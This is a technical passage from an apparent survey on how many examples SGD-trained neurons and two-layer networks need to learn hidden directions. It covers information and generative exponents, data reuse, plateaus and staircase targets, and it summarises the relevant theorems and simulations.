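Under the squared loss, a ReLU student with mean-zero labels of variance 1 also shrinks, and its squared length settles at about η/2, by the equation for q in the previous section. The force from the labels does not depend on the length of a ReLU student, so a short student turns faster, and its effective step size is η/√(η/2) = √(2η). For k ≥ 4, the effective step during the search can be at most of order d^(−(k−2)/2), so η can be at most of order d^(−(k−2)). At k = 4 and d = 10,000, this lowers the limit on η from about 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻⁸, although the number of examples is still of order d^(k−1). If the labels have a positive mean ȳ, the length settles near 0.8ȳ and the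 usual limit applies again.

### A lower bound without the reset

The results so far leave open whether vanilla SGD with a larger step size could be faster than spherical SGD. For k ≥ 3, the lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues covers only small steps. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, by Barzilai and Shamir, closes much of this gap.

They start from the fact that training only ever adds multiples of the inputs to the weights. After n examples,

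w = w₀ − (η/d) Σ aᵢxᵢ.

If the aᵢ were fixed numbers, w would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and its alignment with w* would stay near 1/√d. In training, each aᵢ depends on xᵢ and on all earlier inputs. The theorem shows that the walk still behaves almost isotropically if a few rare examples don't dominate it. Barzilai and Shamir measure this with the gradient condition number

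K = G² / (smallest average of a² during the run),

where G is the largest possible value of |a|. For a ReLU neuron under the correlation loss with labels of ±1, G is 1 and the average of a² is about 1/2, so K is about 2.

The general theorem assumes that

- the inputs have mean zero and light tails in every direction, and their squared lengths stay close to the average;
- the starting weights are independent draws with mean zero, variance 1/d and light tails;
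- |a| never exceeds G;
- the raw step η/d is at most about d^(−1/2), up to logarithms and factors of K.

The step-size limit of d^(−1/2) from the previous section applies to the raw step, so it allows η up to about √d. The proof uses this limit mainly to keep the weights near their initial values until enough examples have arrived for the averages to settle.

The core of the argument compares the growth of the overlap with the growth of the weight vector's length. After n examples, the random steps have changed the overlap by at most about (η/d)G√n and increased the length to at least about (η/d)G√(dn/K). The ratio of these bounds is √(K/d) for every n. The average gradient adds at most (η/d)nψ to the overlap, where ψ is an upper bound on the average gradient's length at the current alignment. Dividing this by the lower bound on the weight vector's length gives (ψ/G)√(nK/d), which stays below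 √(K/d) as long as n is less than about G²/ψ².

The step size η cancels because a larger η speeds up the movement along w* but lengthens the weights in all the other directions by the same factor. For a target with exponent k, ψ is of order ρ^(k−1), which is d^(−(k−1)/2) near the equator, so the neuron stays there for about d^(k−1) examples.

For the correlation loss, Barzilai and Shamir turn this into a theorem for Gaussian inputs, bounded labels and two-layer networks whose output is the sum of their neurons. The activation must have a bounded slope, and the average squared slope must stay above a fixed positive level whatever the variance of z. Up to logarithms, vanilla SGD then needs at least

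d^(max(k−1, 1)) examples

before the loss can change by more than a small fraction of the size of the outputs. A separate argument supplies the bound of order d for k = 1. The neurons don't interact under this loss, so the theorem applies to each one separately and the width can be a large power of d. ReLU, leaky ReLU and softplus satisfy the condition on the slope. The paper also lists the logistic sigmoid, but its average squared slope tends to zero as the variance of z grows, so it fails the condition as printed.

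The lower bound and the upper bound of Braun and colleagues together determine the power of d for a ReLU neuron with bounded labels, the correlation loss and k equal to 1 or an even number. It is the same power as on the sphere. The lower bound does not cover a ReLU under the squared loss or steeper activations, because |a| is unbounded in those cases.

A more general version covers networks of any depth with a linear first layer, and targets that depend on p directions. It assumes that K stays bounded, which Barzilai and Shamir cannot prove for deep networks, and that d is much larger than the square of the first layer's width. Their example target is a product of p smooth, bounded, mean-zero functions of projections onto perpendicular directions. This target has exponent p, so SGD needs about d^(p−1) examples when p is at least 2.

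Earlier lower bounds for gradient methods mostly came from the statistical query framework, in which an algorithm receives averages over the data with an error that an adversary may choose. SGD noise is not adversarial, and Barzilai and Shamir give an example where this matters. Suppose x has coordinates ±1 and the label is one unknown coordinate of x. About log d examples identify that coordinate, and earlier work shows that SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network succeeds with that many. But Barzilai and Shamir's statistical query bound predicts that the number needed is polynomial in d.

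### A target that defeats polynomially many steps

The same method gives a much stronger bound for the target sin(u·x), where u has length √d. For d = 10,000, u·x has a standard deviation of 100, so the sine goes through many periods over the typical range of u·x.

The information exponent of this target is 1 because its degree-1 coefficient is not zero. But that coefficient is √d·e^(−d/2), which is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ at d = 100. The exponent depends only on which coefficient is the first non-zero one, not on its size. If the student's alignment with u is ρ, the part of u·x that is independent of the student's projection of x has variance d(1 − ρ²). Averaging the sine over that part multiplies the signal by e^(−d(1−ρ²)/2), so the average gradient is exponentially small unless the student already points almost exactly along u.

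Barzilai and Shamir prove that, for η ≤ 1, the loss of two-layer networks of the kind described above barely changes for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. At d = 10,000 this is about 2 billion examples, and at d = 1,000,000 about 10⁴³. The proof also works with any exponent below 1/2 in place of 1/3. The theorem holds even for students whose own activation is the sine, so the failure does not come from a lack of expressive power. Other algorithms can learn such targets efficiently.

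### What a constant step size does

Braun and colleagues need a step size that shrinks as d grows. A heuristic argument suggests that a ReLU neuron with free length, trained on the correlation loss, doesn't need this change because its growing length adjusts the step automatically.

Suppose the labels have mean zero and variance 1. By the growth formula for q, a student near the equator has q = q₀ + η²t/2. Once the second term dominates, the effective step size is

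η/√q ≈ √(2/t),

which no longer depends on η. The table starts from length 1.

| Time t | Effective step for η = 1 | For η = 0.1 | For η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

The fixed-length theorem requires a step size somewhat below 1/√T in a run of T steps. When the neuron's length is free, its effective step size is of this order at every moment, without T being set in advance. However, it is at the edge of the range the theorem allows, not inside it.

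Inserting the effective step into the equation for ρ gives

dρ/dt ≈ c√(2/t) ρ^(k−1) − ρ/(2t),

where c is the drift constant of the growth law. At first the second term is larger, and the random movements of the overlap replace what it removes, so ρ stays near 1/√d. The drift takes over when t exceeds about d^(k−2)/(8c²), that is after about d^(k−1) examples. For labels proportional to the fourth Hermite polynomial, c is 0.33 for a ReLU student. At d = 10,000 the drift then takes over after about 1.2 × 10¹² examples. With η = 1 the weights are by then some 7,700 times their initial length, and the neuron is only beginning to find the direction. A spherical student with η = 1 would never leave the equator.

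After the search, the overlap in this example grows in proportion to t and the heated perpendicular part grows no faster than √t, so the alignment tends to 1 at a constant η. This argument is not a proof, because it replaces a fluctuating alignment by its typical size. The theorem of Braun and colleagues does not apply, since η²t is not small. The lower bound of Barzilai and Shamir covers constant step sizes when the labels are bounded, and in that case no constant η can bring the sample count below about d^(k−1).

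The self-adjusting step requires an activation whose slope doesn't increase with the length of the weights. For a z² student trained with the correlation loss, a = −2yz is proportional to √q, which cancels the division by √q. The student's direction therefore moves exactly as it would on the sphere with step size η, while its length grows exponentially.

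## Can the neuron find the direction with fewer examples?

For information exponent k ≥ 3, a neuron that uses each example once needs about d^(k−1) examples. Under the correlation loss, this holds with or without the length reset. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) proves that about d/ε² examples are enough to determine w* up to an error ε if the algorithm may search through all directions. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants, one-pass training uses about 10⁸ examples where 10⁴ would be enough. An exhaustive search takes time exponential in d, but several fast methods need fewer examples than one-pass training, though more than exhaustive search.

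### One-pass updates use the label linearly

Under the correlation loss, the step (η/d) y σ′(z) x is proportional to the label y, and the extra term of the squared loss does not contain y. For either loss, the average step therefore depends on w* only through averages of the form E[y φ(x)], where φ is a function of the input. Theorists call such an average a correlational statistical query.

The information exponent measures how hard a target is for algorithms that rely on these averages. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) summarises a lower bound from 2022, under which such an algorithm needs about d^(k/2) examples for k ≥ 2 if each average has an error of about 1/√n. The bound is only a guide for SGD, because SGD's noise is not adversarial. For k ≥ 3, one-pass SGD needs about d^(k−1) examples,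 which is more than the bound requires.

A general statistical query is an average E[φ(x, y)], where φ can depend on the label y in any way. For example, replacing y with y² gives an average that the one-pass step never computes.

### The generative exponent

Damian and colleagues define an exponent that does not depend on how an algorithm uses the label. For each degree j ≥ 1, let ζⱼ(y) be the average of hⱼ(z*) over all inputs with label y. The generative exponent k* is the smallest j for which ζⱼ(y) is non-zero with positive probability. The information exponent k is the smallest j for which the average of y·ζⱼ(y) is non-zero, so k* is at most k. Equivalently, k* is the smallest information exponent that can be obtained by replacing y with a transformed label T(y) that has a finite mean square.

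The target with k = 3 from earlier sections shows how much a transformation can change. Write u for the teacher's projection z*, so that the label is y = u³ − 3u. For a standard Gaussian, u², u⁴, u⁶, u⁸ and u¹⁰ have averages 1, 3, 15, 105 and 945. Expanding the powers gives these values:

| Label used | Average of label × u | Average of label × (u² − 1) | Information exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 | 3 |
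| y² | 0 | 105 − 90 + 27 − 6 = 36 | 2 |
| y³ | 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324 | 0 | 1 |

For the target y = u³ − 3u, cubing the labels reduces the number of examples needed from about d² to about d. Without cubing, the product yu = u⁴ − 3u² averages to zero, because its negative values at |u| < √3 exactly cancel its positive values at |u| > √3. Cubing gives more weight to large labels, so the positive part outweighs the negative part. These large labels also determine the sign of u, because a label above 2 can only come from u > 2.

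If the link function is even, u and −u produce the same label, so no transformation of the labels can distinguish them. Damian and colleagues show that, among non-constant polynomials, k* is 2 for the even ones and 1 for the rest, whatever their information exponent. For example, the target u⁴ − 6u² + 3 has k = 4 but k* = 2, and squaring its labels gives them a degree-2 term.

Some targets stay hard even when the labels are transformed. The function u²e^(−u²) has k = k* = 4. Each label between 0 and 1/e comes from two values of u², one below 1 and one above, and given the label their probabilities are proportional to 1/|u² − 1|. The average of u² − 1 is therefore zero for every label, so no transformation can restore the degree-2 term. Damian and colleagues construct smooth link functions with any chosen value of k*. Transformations also don't help when the labels take only the values +1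 and −1, the case covered by the theorem of Braun and colleagues, because every function of such a label is linear in it.

The label y = uξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, has mean zero for every u, so its information exponent is infinite. Its square has mean u², so k* = 2.

For k* ≥ 2, Damian and colleagues prove that statistical-query algorithms that make only polynomially many queries need about d^(k*/2) examples. They prove a matching bound for tests based on low-degree polynomials. These bounds cover large classes of algorithms, but not lattice-reduction algorithms, which need fewer examples for some noise-free targets with periodic link functions.

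They also give an algorithm that needs on the order of d^(k*/2) examples, but it does not train a neuron. It replaces each label y by a suitable function of y, multiplies the new label by the degree-k* Hermite tensor of the input, and averages over the examples. It then contracts the average to a d × d matrix or a vector of length d, and computes a first estimate of w* from the result.

### Using an example twice

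An ordinary gradient step can transform the labels without any change to the loss, if training uses the same example twice. Start from weights w of length 1 and take a trial step with step size η₁ under the correlation loss:

w′ = w + (η₁/d) y σ′(z) x.

The trial step hardly changes the direction of w, because its length is of order 1/√d. But it changes the projection of this particular input by an amount that does not shrink with d, since |x|² is close to d:

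z′ = w′·x ≈ z + η₁ y σ′(z).

Now compute the gradient again, on the same example but at w′, and use it for the real step from w, with step size η₂. The step adds (η₂/d) y σ′(z′) x. Expanding σ′ around z gives

y σ′(z′) = y σ′(z) + η₁ y² σ′(z)σ″(z) + ½η₁² y³ σ′(z)²σ‴(z) + …

The first term is the ordinary one-pass update. The later terms contain the square, the cube and higher powers of the label.

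When the student and teacher both have activation z³ − 3z, the series stops after the third term. Near the equator, and with a length reset, the three terms increase the overlap at rates 18η₂m², 1,296η₁η₂m and 17,496η₁²η₂. The coefficient 17,496 is 3 × 324 × 18, where 324 comes from the table above and 18 is the average of σ′(z)². The next table gives these rates, in units of η₂, at m = 0.01, the typical starting overlap for d = 10,000.

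| Trial step η₁ | Push from y | Push from y² | Push from y³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0018 | 0.00013 | 0.000002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.0013 | 0.00017 |
| 0.001 | 0.0018 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.13 | 1.75 |

At η₁ = 0.01, the cubed label pushes the neuron towards w* about a thousand times harder than the one-pass update. This push also exists at m = 0, so it carries a neuron with a negative starting overlap across the equator. The powers of the label also add noise, raising the mean square of the factor that multiplies x from 108 to about 6,700. This requires a smaller η₂, but the reduction does not grow with d.

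The signs depend on the activation. For the erf neuron, the average of σ′(z)²σ‴(z) is −0.19, so the cubed label pushes the neuron towards −w*. The theorems on data reuse therefore need conditions on such averages.

### The results of 2024

The idea of a hidden transformation in reused data comes from Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. They take two gradient steps under the squared loss on one batch of αd examples, for any fixed α > 0. The first step may not increase the weights' overlap with w*, but it adds a component along every input in the batch, with a size that depends on that input's label. The other inputs add noise of order 1 to the weights' projection onto each input. In the second step, the dependence on the label produces overlap with w*.

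Their theorem shows that the overlap stays positive as d grows for any target that some polynomial transforms into a function with information exponent 1. The activation must be analytic, and its average slope and all its derivatives at 0 must be non-zero. If the target is an even function, the neuron fails to find the direction in any fixed number of steps on a batch of this size.

In their simulation at d = 5,000, a single ReLU neuron aligned with the target z³ − 3z after two steps on the same 15,000 examples. When each step used a fresh batch, it learned nothing. The theorem does not cover the ReLU, which has a kink at 0. With this kink, the label can affect the second step by lowering an input's projection below zero in the first. This happens when the label is negative, and the neuron then ignores that input in the second step.

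Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, reduce the batch to a single example. They use the trial step and real step described above, with the correlation loss and a length reset. This update is known in optimisation as the extragradient method. With a trial step η₁ that does not depend on d, they prove weak recovery after

- a number of examples proportional to d, with constant η₂, if some polynomial of the label has exponent 1;
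- a number proportional to d(log d)², with η₂ of order 1/log d, if the best polynomial of the label has exponent 2.

At d = 10,000 the second count is about 850,000, up to a constant, compared with 10¹² for a one-pass neuron learning a target with k = 4. The activation must be analytic with bounded first and second derivatives, and averages such as E[σ′(z)²σ‴(z)] must be non-zero. Adding a random constant to the neuron's input makes these averages non-zero for non-polynomial activations. The neuron must also start on the right side of the equator. In simulations with ReLU students, the count for targets of degree 3 and 4 grew with d as predicted.

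Lee and colleagues go from weak recovery to a small prediction error. They train a two-layer network, taking two steps on each fresh example, and then fit the output weights. For any polynomial target, the network reaches a mean squared error of order ε² from about d/ε² + 1/ε⁸ examples, up to powers of log d. They first show that some power of the label has an exponent of at most 2, or exactly 1 if the target is not even. The power needed depends only on the polynomial's degree and, for exponent 1, on the size of its odd part.

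If the I-th power of the label is needed, the useful term shrinks as the I-th power of the step size, while the overlap lost in the length reset shrinks only as the square. For large I, smaller steps therefore make the useful term smaller relative to the lost overlap. Lee and colleagues solve this by moving the weights most of the way back after each pair of steps. Keeping a fraction c of the movement multiplies the useful term by c and the lost overlap by c², so a small enough c leaves a net gain.

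Reusing data provably gives weak recovery of a general target from about d examples if k* = 1, d log d if k* = 2 and d^(k*−1) if k* ≥ 3, times a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly. This requires a starting overlap that exceeds 1/√d by a slowly growing factor, and an activation that suits the target's exponents and the power of the label that lowers them. The counts are the one-pass counts with k replaced by k*, but for k* ≥ 3 they are still higher than the tensor algorithm's d^(k*/2).

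### The step size decides which exponent applies

In the table of pushes, a trial step of 0.00001 leaves the ordinary one-pass term in charge. *From Information to Generative Exponent* turns this observation into a theorem for a broad class of updates on the sphere. Let kᵢ be the information exponent of the i-th power of the label. If the real step is as large as the noise allows, the number of examples that training needs is, up to logarithms, the smallest of the values

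η₁^(−2(i−1)) · d^max(kᵢ−1, 1), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

This many examples are both necessary and sufficient, assuming that the trial step η₁ is at most order 1, the activation is a polynomial, the link function grows at most polynomially, and the coefficients of the terms that matter are positive.

For the target z³ − 3z, the exponents are 3, 2 and 1, so the number of examples needed is the smaller of d² and d/η₁². Using each example twice doesn't reduce this number when η₁ is below order 1/√d. As η₁ rises from 1/√d to 1, the number falls smoothly from d² to d. The third term, d/η₁⁴, is never the smallest for η₁ below 1, because the push from y² grows with the overlap and soon exceeds the constant push from y³.

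The result may explain why the best proven sample counts for gradient flow on a fixed dataset still depend on the information exponent, even though gradient flow reuses all the data at every moment. The steps of gradient flow are infinitely small, so a single repetition transforms nothing. But many small steps on the same inputs can add up to a large change in their projections. For this reason, Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow to learn the same new directions, though neither paper proves it.

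*Alternating SGD*, also from *From Information to Generative Exponent*, transforms the label without a second step on w. The neuron's output is aσ(z), where a is a trainable weight that starts at 1. Each example first changes a by η yσ(z), and the new a then multiplies the update of w, which adds the term η y²σ(z)σ′(z). The number of examples needed is the smaller of d^(k−1) and d^max(k₂−1, 1)/η², and here η is not divided by d. In simulations with z³ − 3z at d = 50, this number stayed constant up to a threshold step size and then fell as 1/η².

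Training on the absolute error |ŷ − y| has a similar effect in a single pass. When the student's outputs are small, the update contains sign(y) instead of y. For y = u³ − 3u, the average of sign(y)·u is about −0.44, so the exponent drops from 3 to 1. A student whose activation has positive average slope then turns towards −w*, or towards w* if its output weight is negative.

### Many passes over the same data

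Even targets have k* ≥ 2, so transforming their labels cannot remove the log d from the d log d examples needed. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, ask whether repeated passes over the data can. The log d arises because the overlap must grow by a factor of about √d, and a one-pass neuron needs about d fresh examples for each constant factor of growth. Full-batch gradient descent can reuse the same examples throughout.

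Whether it succeeds depends on the activation. For z² and the correlation loss on the sphere, gradient flow on n examples converges to the top eigenvector of the matrix

A = (2/n) Σ yᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ.

On average, A is 2E[u⁴] = 6 along w* and 2 in every direction orthogonal to it. The largest of n labels is about 2 log n, and the example with that label adds about 4d log n/n in the direction of its own input. This exceeds the gap of 4 between w* and the other directions when n is below d log n, or about 117,000 examples at d = 10,000. The neuron then aligns with that input. Kovačević and colleagues prove that the final overlap tends to zero whenever n grows more slowly than d log d.

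Capping the activation removes these outliers. If σ(z) equals z² until z² reaches a bound M and is constant beyond that, both the labels and the student's outputs are bounded. For a smooth version of this activation, Kovačević and colleagues prove that n ≥ CM⁴d examples are enough, for some constant C, and that the final alignment approaches 1 as M and n/d grow. A one-pass neuron with the same activation still needs about d log d examples, at least when the step size η does not grow with d. In their simulations with M = 8, the curves for different d nearly coincided when plotted against n/d.

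That proof does not bound the training time, but a second one does, for the squared loss with a free length, the sharply capped activation and a start of length d^(−15). As long as the weights are tiny, training amounts to repeated multiplication by a matrix like A. The direction settles first, then the length grows, and the weights converge to exactly w* or −w*. The first phase takes a number of steps proportional to log d. Each step averages over all n examples, and its raw size η/d can be up to c/M², for a constant c. The simulations used starts of length 1/d², so training probably doesn't need a start as small as d^(−15).

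The gain over one-pass training here is a factor of log d, which is about 9 at d = 10,000. Constants such as CM⁴ could easily outweigh it.

### The signal-to-noise ratio of online training

For k* ≥ 3, data reuse still leaves a gap between d^(k*−1) and d^(k*/2). In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute this gap to the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient. They define this ratio as the square of the average component of a one-example gradient along w*, divided by the gradient's mean squared length.

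Suppose the labels already have exponent k*. At a random start, the expected gradient has a component along w* of order d^(−(k*−1)/2), and the mean squared length of a single-example gradient is of order d, so the ratio of the squared component to the mean squared length is about d^(−k*). Averaging over n examples multiplies this ratio by n. One step improves on a random direction only if the square root of the resulting ratio exceeds 1/√d, which requires n ≥ d^(k*−1).

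Chen and colleagues raise the ratio by averaging over weights as well as examples. They replace w with many perturbed copies, each a random unit vector plus γw, rescaled to length 1, where γ ≈ d^(−1/4). They compute the gradient at every copy on the same examples and average the results. The copies are almost perpendicular to each other, so if the activation contains only Hermite polynomials of degree k* and higher, their responses to the same input are almost uncorrelated and much of the noise cancels.

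For k* = 4 and d = 10,000, the orders of magnitude are as follows:

| Gradient | Average component along w* | Noise along w* from n examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At w only | 10⁻⁶ | 1/√n | 10¹² |
| Averaged over perturbed copies | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³/√n | 10⁸ |

The perturbation weakens the signal tenfold but reduces the noise a thousandfold. Averaging gradients over nearby weights amounts to gradient descent on a smoothed version of the loss. Damian and co-workers introduced this smoothing in 2023 for correlational updates, where it lowers the number of examples needed from d^(k−1) to d^(k/2).

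Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches an alignment close to 1 with about d^(k*/2) examples when k* ≥ 2 and about d when k* = 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a simulation with the link function z²e^(−z²), the number of examples grew roughly as d², as predicted. A variant of the algorithm needs about s^(k*) examples when the hidden direction has only s non-zero coordinates and s is much smaller than √d.

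The algorithm needs fewer examples, but its training procedure is very different from ordinary SGD. The designer must know k* to choose the activation, and the construction for general targets uses a specially designed random loss. The algorithm also needs about d^((k*+1)/2) perturbed copies of each neuron, or 10¹⁰ for k* = 4 at d = 10,000.

The table below compares the methods. Counts omit constants and, unless shown, logarithms.

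| Method | Update | Governing exponent | Examples | Activation, step size and batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass spherical SGD (Ben Arous and colleagues) | Linear in the label | k | d for k = 1; d log d for k = 2; d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3 | Student and teacher share the activation; η of order d^(−(k−2)/2) for k ≥ 3; one example |
| Two steps on one batch (Dandi and colleagues) | Second step contains powers of the label | k*, which must be 1 through a polynomial | αd, for any α > 0 | Analytic, all derivatives non-zero at 0; suitable constant η; whole batch |
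| Trial step and real step (Arnaboldi and colleagues) | Powers of the label | k*, restricted to polynomials of the label | d for exponent 1; d(log d)² for exponent 2 | Analytic, first two derivatives bounded; constant η₁, η₂ constant or of order 1/log d; one example |
| Two steps, then partial return (Lee and colleagues) | Powers of the label | k* | d for k* = 1; d log d for k* = 2; d^(k*−1) for k* ≥ 3 | Activation suited to the target; small η that shrinks slowly with d; one example |
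| Trial step of any size (*From Information to Generative Exponent*) | Powers of the label, weighted by η₁ | Between k and k*, depending on η₁ | For z³ − 3z, the smaller of d² and d/η₁² | Polynomial; η₁ at most of order 1, η₂ as large as noise allows; one example |
| Full-batch descent (Kovačević and colleagues) | Many steps on all the data | k = k* = 2 | d if capped; for plain z² on the sphere, at least d log d | Quadratic, capped at a constant; raw step η/d constant for the timed result; all n examples |
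| Perturbed weights (Chen and colleagues) | Transformed label, gradient averaged over copies | k* | d for k* = 1; d^(k*/2) for k* ≥ 2 | No Hermite terms of degree 1 to k* − 1; large steps of normalised length; fresh batch of about d^(k*/2), at least d, at each of about log d steps |

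## How do several neurons come to span the hidden subspace?

A network with K student neurons has the output ŷ = σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(w_K·x). Suppose the teacher has the same form, with M neurons whose hidden directions w*₁, …, w*_M have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The overlap m and the squared norm q of a single neuron then become two tables of numbers,

mᵢₙ = wᵢ·w*ₙ and qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ.

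The diagonal entries of q are the squared lengths of the students' weight vectors, and the other entries show how far two students point the same way. The one-neuron calculation goes through as before. With zᵢ = wᵢ·x, z*ₙ = w*ₙ·x and aᵢ = (ŷ − y)σ′(zᵢ), it gives

dmᵢₙ/dt = −η E[aᵢ z*ₙ]

dqᵢⱼ/dt = −η E[aᵢ zⱼ] − η E[aⱼ zᵢ] + η² E[aᵢ aⱼ].

Two students and two teachers need seven numbers: four overlaps, two squared lengths and the inner product of the two students.

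Every neuron is updated using the same error ŷ − y, which contains the outputs of all the others. Under the correlation loss, aᵢ = −yσ′(zᵢ) contains no other neuron's output, so each neuron learns as if it were alone. The one-neuron results then apply almost directly, so the signal at a random start is weak and the search uses most of the examples. But those results don't cover interactions between neurons. Two neurons can stay identical or converge to the same direction, and one neuron can remove the part of the error that would have guided another.

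### Two students and two teachers

With the erf activation, a small step size, and two students whose weights are near zero, the error is close to −y. Since both teachers contribute equally to y, this error pushes all four overlaps up at the same rate, about 0.45η. Both students turn towards the average direction, w*₁ + w*₂, and the network approaches a state where it hardly changes. Saad and Solla solved for this state with any number of neurons. For two students and two teachers, their formulas give the middle row of this table.

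| State | Overlap with own teacher | Overlap with the other teacher | Squared length | Inner product of the students | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Plateau | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.0116 |
| End of training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the plateau the two students have the same weight vector, at 45 degrees to each teacher. The loss has already fallen by more than 96 per cent, because erf is nearly linear over most of the range of a standard Gaussian. Its linear part accounts for 3/π, or 95.5 per cent, of its variance. The sum of the teachers' linear parts is proportional to z*₁ + z*₂, which depends only on their average direction, so the two teachers can be distinguished only through the small nonlinear part.

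Identical students receive identical gradients and stay identical, but random starting weights make them differ. If student 1 starts slightly more aligned with teacher 1 and student 2 with teacher 2, these differences grow until each student learns one teacher. Physicists call this step specialisation. The students' overlaps with the teachers separate first, and the inner product of the two students falls later.

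### How long the plateau lasts

Saad and Solla linearised the small-step equations around the plateau. They found that the lean grows by a factor of e in a time

(π/2K) (2K − 1)^(1/2) (2K + 1)^(3/2) / η,

which is 15.2/η for two neurons, 21.7/η for three and about 2πK/η for many. The plateau therefore lasts for a number of such periods equal to the logarithm of 1 divided by the initial lean, roughly speaking. At d = 10,000 the lean starts at about 0.01, which means 4.6 periods. With two neurons and η = 0.1, that is about 700 units of time, or seven million examples. A lone erf neuron at the same step size reduces its squared perpendicular part by a factor of e every 14 units.

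In the three-neuron example from 1995, the starting overlaps are at most 10⁻¹², so the lean needs at least 27 periods to grow, six times as many as at d = 10,000. The loss on this plateau is 0.0203, down from 0.5 at zero weights. In runs with other step sizes, the time on the plateau was inversely proportional to η.

A larger step size η shortens the plateau but raises the loss there. With two neurons, noise heating gives each student an excess squared length Δ, which adds about 0.49Δ to the loss. The step size also has an upper limit. For many neurons, Saad and Solla's formula for the largest η at which the students can converge to the teachers simplifies to √3π/K, or about 5.4/K. The limit falls as K grows because all K neurons respond to the same error, so their corrections add up and each must be smaller to avoid overshooting.

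If the teacher has more neurons than the student, some loss remains. For large K, it is about 0.0075 per missing neuron, which equals half the variance of the nonlinear part of one erf function. The student's neurons together reproduce the linear part of each missing neuron but not the nonlinear part.

### One new coordinate at a time

The erf network learns the average direction first and the difference between the teachers second. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) gives a general rule for which targets a network can learn in such steps from a number of examples proportional to d. The inputs have coordinates of +1 or −1, and the target depends on a few unknown coordinates, here called z₁, z₂ and so on. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of distinct coordinates. The target has the merged-staircase property if these products can be ordered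 so that each contains at most one coordinate that has not appeared before.

The target z₁ + z₁z₂ has the property, and z₁z₂z₃ does not. To see why this matters, follow one neuron under the correlation loss, with overlaps m₁, m₂ and m₃ with the three hidden directions. The calculation is exact for Gaussian inputs and nearly so for ±1 inputs when the weights are spread out. Let cⱼ be the average of the j-th derivative of σ at the neuron's projection. The average of yσ(w·x) is then c₁m₁ + c₂m₁m₂ for the first target and c₃m₁m₂m₃ for the second. Leaving out small terms that come from the length of w, the overlaps obey

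- for z₁ + z₁z₂: dm₁/dt = η(c₁ + c₂m₂) and dm₂/dt = ηc₂m₁
- for z₁z₂z₃: dm₁/dt = ηc₃m₂m₃, and likewise for m₂ and m₃.

With z₁ + z₁z₂, the overlap m₁ grows at once in any dimension. Once m₁ is of order 1, the force from z₁z₂ on m₂ does not depend on d either. If every cⱼ is 1, both overlaps reach 0.5 after a time of about 1/η. With z₁z₂z₃, the force on each overlap is a product of two small numbers. Starting from m₁ = m₂ = m₃ = 0.01, the overlaps take a time of 98/η to reach 0.5, and from 0.001, the typical value at d = 1,000,000, they take 998/η. This is the growth law for information exponent 3. As for a single neuron, the noise also forces η down to order 1/√d, so the search takes about d² examples. If c₃m₁m₂m₃ is negative at the start, all three overlaps shrink. Output weights of random sign ensure that this product starts positive for about half the neurons in a wide network.

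In the limit of large d, the overlaps with the hidden coordinates start at exactly zero, and Abbe and colleagues use this to prove that the property is necessary. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the push on m₂ is proportional to m₁m₃ and the push on m₃ to m₁m₂. Both overlaps therefore stay at zero for any fixed rescaled time, so the network never learns the product. Conversely, a target with the property is learnable with suitable settings for almost every choice of its coefficients. The general proof uses an activation built from a polynomial of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of hidden coordinates, but for plain staircases such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, a smooth activation whose first P derivatives at zero are non-zero is enough. In a simulation with d = 100 and 100 neurons, the network learned the four products of such a staircase in order of degree. Methods with fixed features need about d³ examples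 for both z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, because the number of examples they need depends only on the target's degree.

The exceptional coefficients come from symmetry. Swapping coordinate 1 with coordinate 2 and, at the same time, coordinate 3 with coordinate 4 leaves the target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ unchanged. Every neuron then keeps m₁ = m₂ and m₃ = m₄, so the network gives the products z₁z₃ and z₂z₃ equal weight, although the target contains only z₁z₃.

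### Larger leaps

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, use the leap to measure how far a target departs from a staircase. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any one of the target's products introduces, when the products are ordered to make this number as small as possible. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the plain coordinates, and a new coordinate counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. A target with one hidden direction and information exponent k therefore has leap k.

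They conjecture that, for all but a negligible set of coefficients, a standard network trained online needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) examples, up to logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Online SGD | Fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d | d⁴ |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | d | d⁴ |
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | d² | d³ |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d³ | d⁴ |

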